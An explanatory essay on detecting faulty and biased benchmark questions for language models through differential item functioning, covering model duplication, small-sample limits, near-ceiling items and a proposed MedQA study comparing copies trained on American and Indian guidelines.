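In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions where the pattern of models' right and wrong answers didn't match their results on the rest of the test. Human experts read the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. On MedQA, where 91 models had answered 998 questions, two medical professionals found missing images, missing clinical details and answer options too similar to tell apart. On GSM8K, many of the faults were in the scoring software, which marked "$7.00" wrong when the key was "$7".

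Some of the faults are societal bias. In MMLU's Clinical Knowledge, the experts found questions that rely on rankings or figures that vary by place or year, such as which condition is the "second most common". The annotators for Global MMLU had found nothing culturally sensitive in their sample of 50 questions from this subject. A Thai-speaking reviewer also found questions in a Thai exam that had no single right answer because they asked for a judgement based on cultural norms. In both cases, the statistics were used only to select questions for review, and the experts recognised the bias.

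The list of suspicious questions depends heavily on which models take the test. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by ability and flagged questions that stronger models got wrong unexpectedly often. They flagged 3.79% of GSM8K with six Qwen2.5 models, but 28.13% with a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. The rate for MATH varied less, between 4.25% and 8.18%. Models in a mixed group have different strengths, so a stronger model can fail a question that a weaker one gets right even if nothing is wrong with the question.

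### Many models, few independent ones

Two language models can be near copies of each other, more alike than human candidates who share a school or a textbook. If a hundred people each adapt the same Llama model, their versions will inherit many of the same gaps. Counting them as a hundred independent test-takers makes chance differences look significant.

Researchers can remove some of the duplication. Land and Bikel excluded models so that no two had answer patterns correlated at 0.8 or more. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Zheng and Yang included at most five models per owner in each family when measuring DIF, and only one when comparing rankings.

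Models with different owners can still be related. Two owners in opposite halves of Zheng and Yang's study may both have adapted the same original Llama, so some of the agreement between the halves could come from that shared starting point. The researchers also repeated the analysis without models whose names suggested they were merged, adapted or distilled from others, and the changes in order remained. This makes duplication a less likely explanation, although a name doesn't always reveal a model's origins.

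Removing duplicates leaves fewer test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of models, questions and methods in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. The methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Real collections of models often have both problems. For example, the six chatbots in the student comparison fell into a weaker older group and a stronger newer one.

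### Is it an ability or a bias?

Matching models on their total score can create DIF if the test measures several abilities, as it can with human candidates. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. A statistical model with three abilities (for direct requests, requests inside a longer story, and requests for copyrighted text) predicted answers better than any with a single ability. When the team matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall refusal, a handful of questions showed DIF. Most of these no longer showed it when the team matched the models on the narrower abilities.

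For example, if one company's models are unusually strict about copyright, they will appear to have an advantage on every copyright question unless they are compared with equally strict models.

But narrow matching can also remove the bias that an auditor wants to find. If 100 questions in a medical test depend on American guidelines, models may well differ in their general ability to answer such questions. Zheng and Yang's method, which uses up to 128 numbers per model, could treat knowledge of American guidelines as one more ability and report no DIF on any of the 100. The models' answers can't show whether that knowledge counts as ability or bias, because that depends on what the test is meant to measure. It counts as ability in a test for American doctors but as bias in a test of medicine in general.

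Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. With groups that small, a gap on a single question must be about 36 percentage points to be statistically significant, before correcting for testing hundreds of questions. Some of the flags may have disappeared partly because the study could detect only very large differences.

### Questions that every model gets right

DIF is hard to detect on a question that few test-takers get wrong. If 80 models, 40 from each of two groups, all score about 96% on MedQA, about three of them will miss a typical question. Even if all three belong to the same group, that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence of DIF.

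Stewart and colleagues had to set aside three of their four datasets because models passed 92% to 94% of the questions. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions, 8% of their collection, because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one.

Testing weaker models restores the variation. MedQA still separates small models, and average scores on MedMCQA are lower. But the results then apply to those weaker models, and the best models may have no trouble with a question that weaker ones get wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes avoiding this problem with measures of ability and difficulty that do not come from comparing a particular set of models.

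A bias that all models share is harder to detect. If the answer key has the same bias, as in the question about the woman with chest pain after a long flight, neither DIF between model families nor an audit of answer keys will flag the question. If the key is correct, all the models will get the question wrong. Land and Bikel check the key when every model disagrees with it, but a reviewer would have to work out whether the key or the models were wrong.

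Adding doctors as test-takers would help if they don't share the prejudice. Otherwise, the auditor would need a swap test or a clinical review of the answer key.

### A feasible design for MedQA

Nobody appears to have published a DIF analysis of language models on MedQA, MedMCQA or MATH. For GSM8K, the closest work is Dhar and colleagues' comparison of languages, which covers 250 of its problems. *LLMs as Math Examinees* (2026) announced a DIF study of 300 models, but on an international school mathematics test rather than any of these benchmarks.

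A study of MedQA could create its own groups of models instead of relying on existing model families. The researchers would take 20 open models from different developers, all small enough to score around 70%. They would train one copy of each on American clinical guidelines and another on the same amount of Indian guidance. The two copies would differ in a known way, much as doctors trained in different countries do, and comparing each pair would cancel out the original model's strengths.

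Before seeing any results, doctors from both countries would choose 100 MedQA questions whose answers depend on American guidelines or practice, and 200 whose answers are the same in both countries. Half of the 200 would be used to match the copies on general medical ability, so that the matching score doesn't contain the suspected bias. The other half, similar to the first 100 questions in subject and difficulty, would be a control.

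Twenty pairs are too few to test questions one at a time. At 70% accuracy, a gap on a single question would have to reach about 28 percentage points to be significant. Testing the 100 American questions together and comparing them with the control questions would lower the threshold to about four points. These rough figures assume the answers are independent.

If the copies with American training did eight points better on the American questions and no better on the controls, part of the MedQA score would reflect knowledge of American practice. A hospital in Delhi could then ask for a score without those questions. If there were no difference, the researchers would need to check whether the training had worked, for example by asking the models to state the guidelines directly.

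Human answers would be a valuable addition, and researchers can sometimes obtain data on candidates' performance. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) used questions from the USMLE and the American physician assistant exam, along with data on how hard candidates had found them. A DIF analysis would also need each candidate's answers to individual questions, because a question's overall difficulty doesn't show how candidates of equal ability performed. It would need each model's answers for the same reason. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for every question, which would let other researchers run these comparisons without paying to test the models again.
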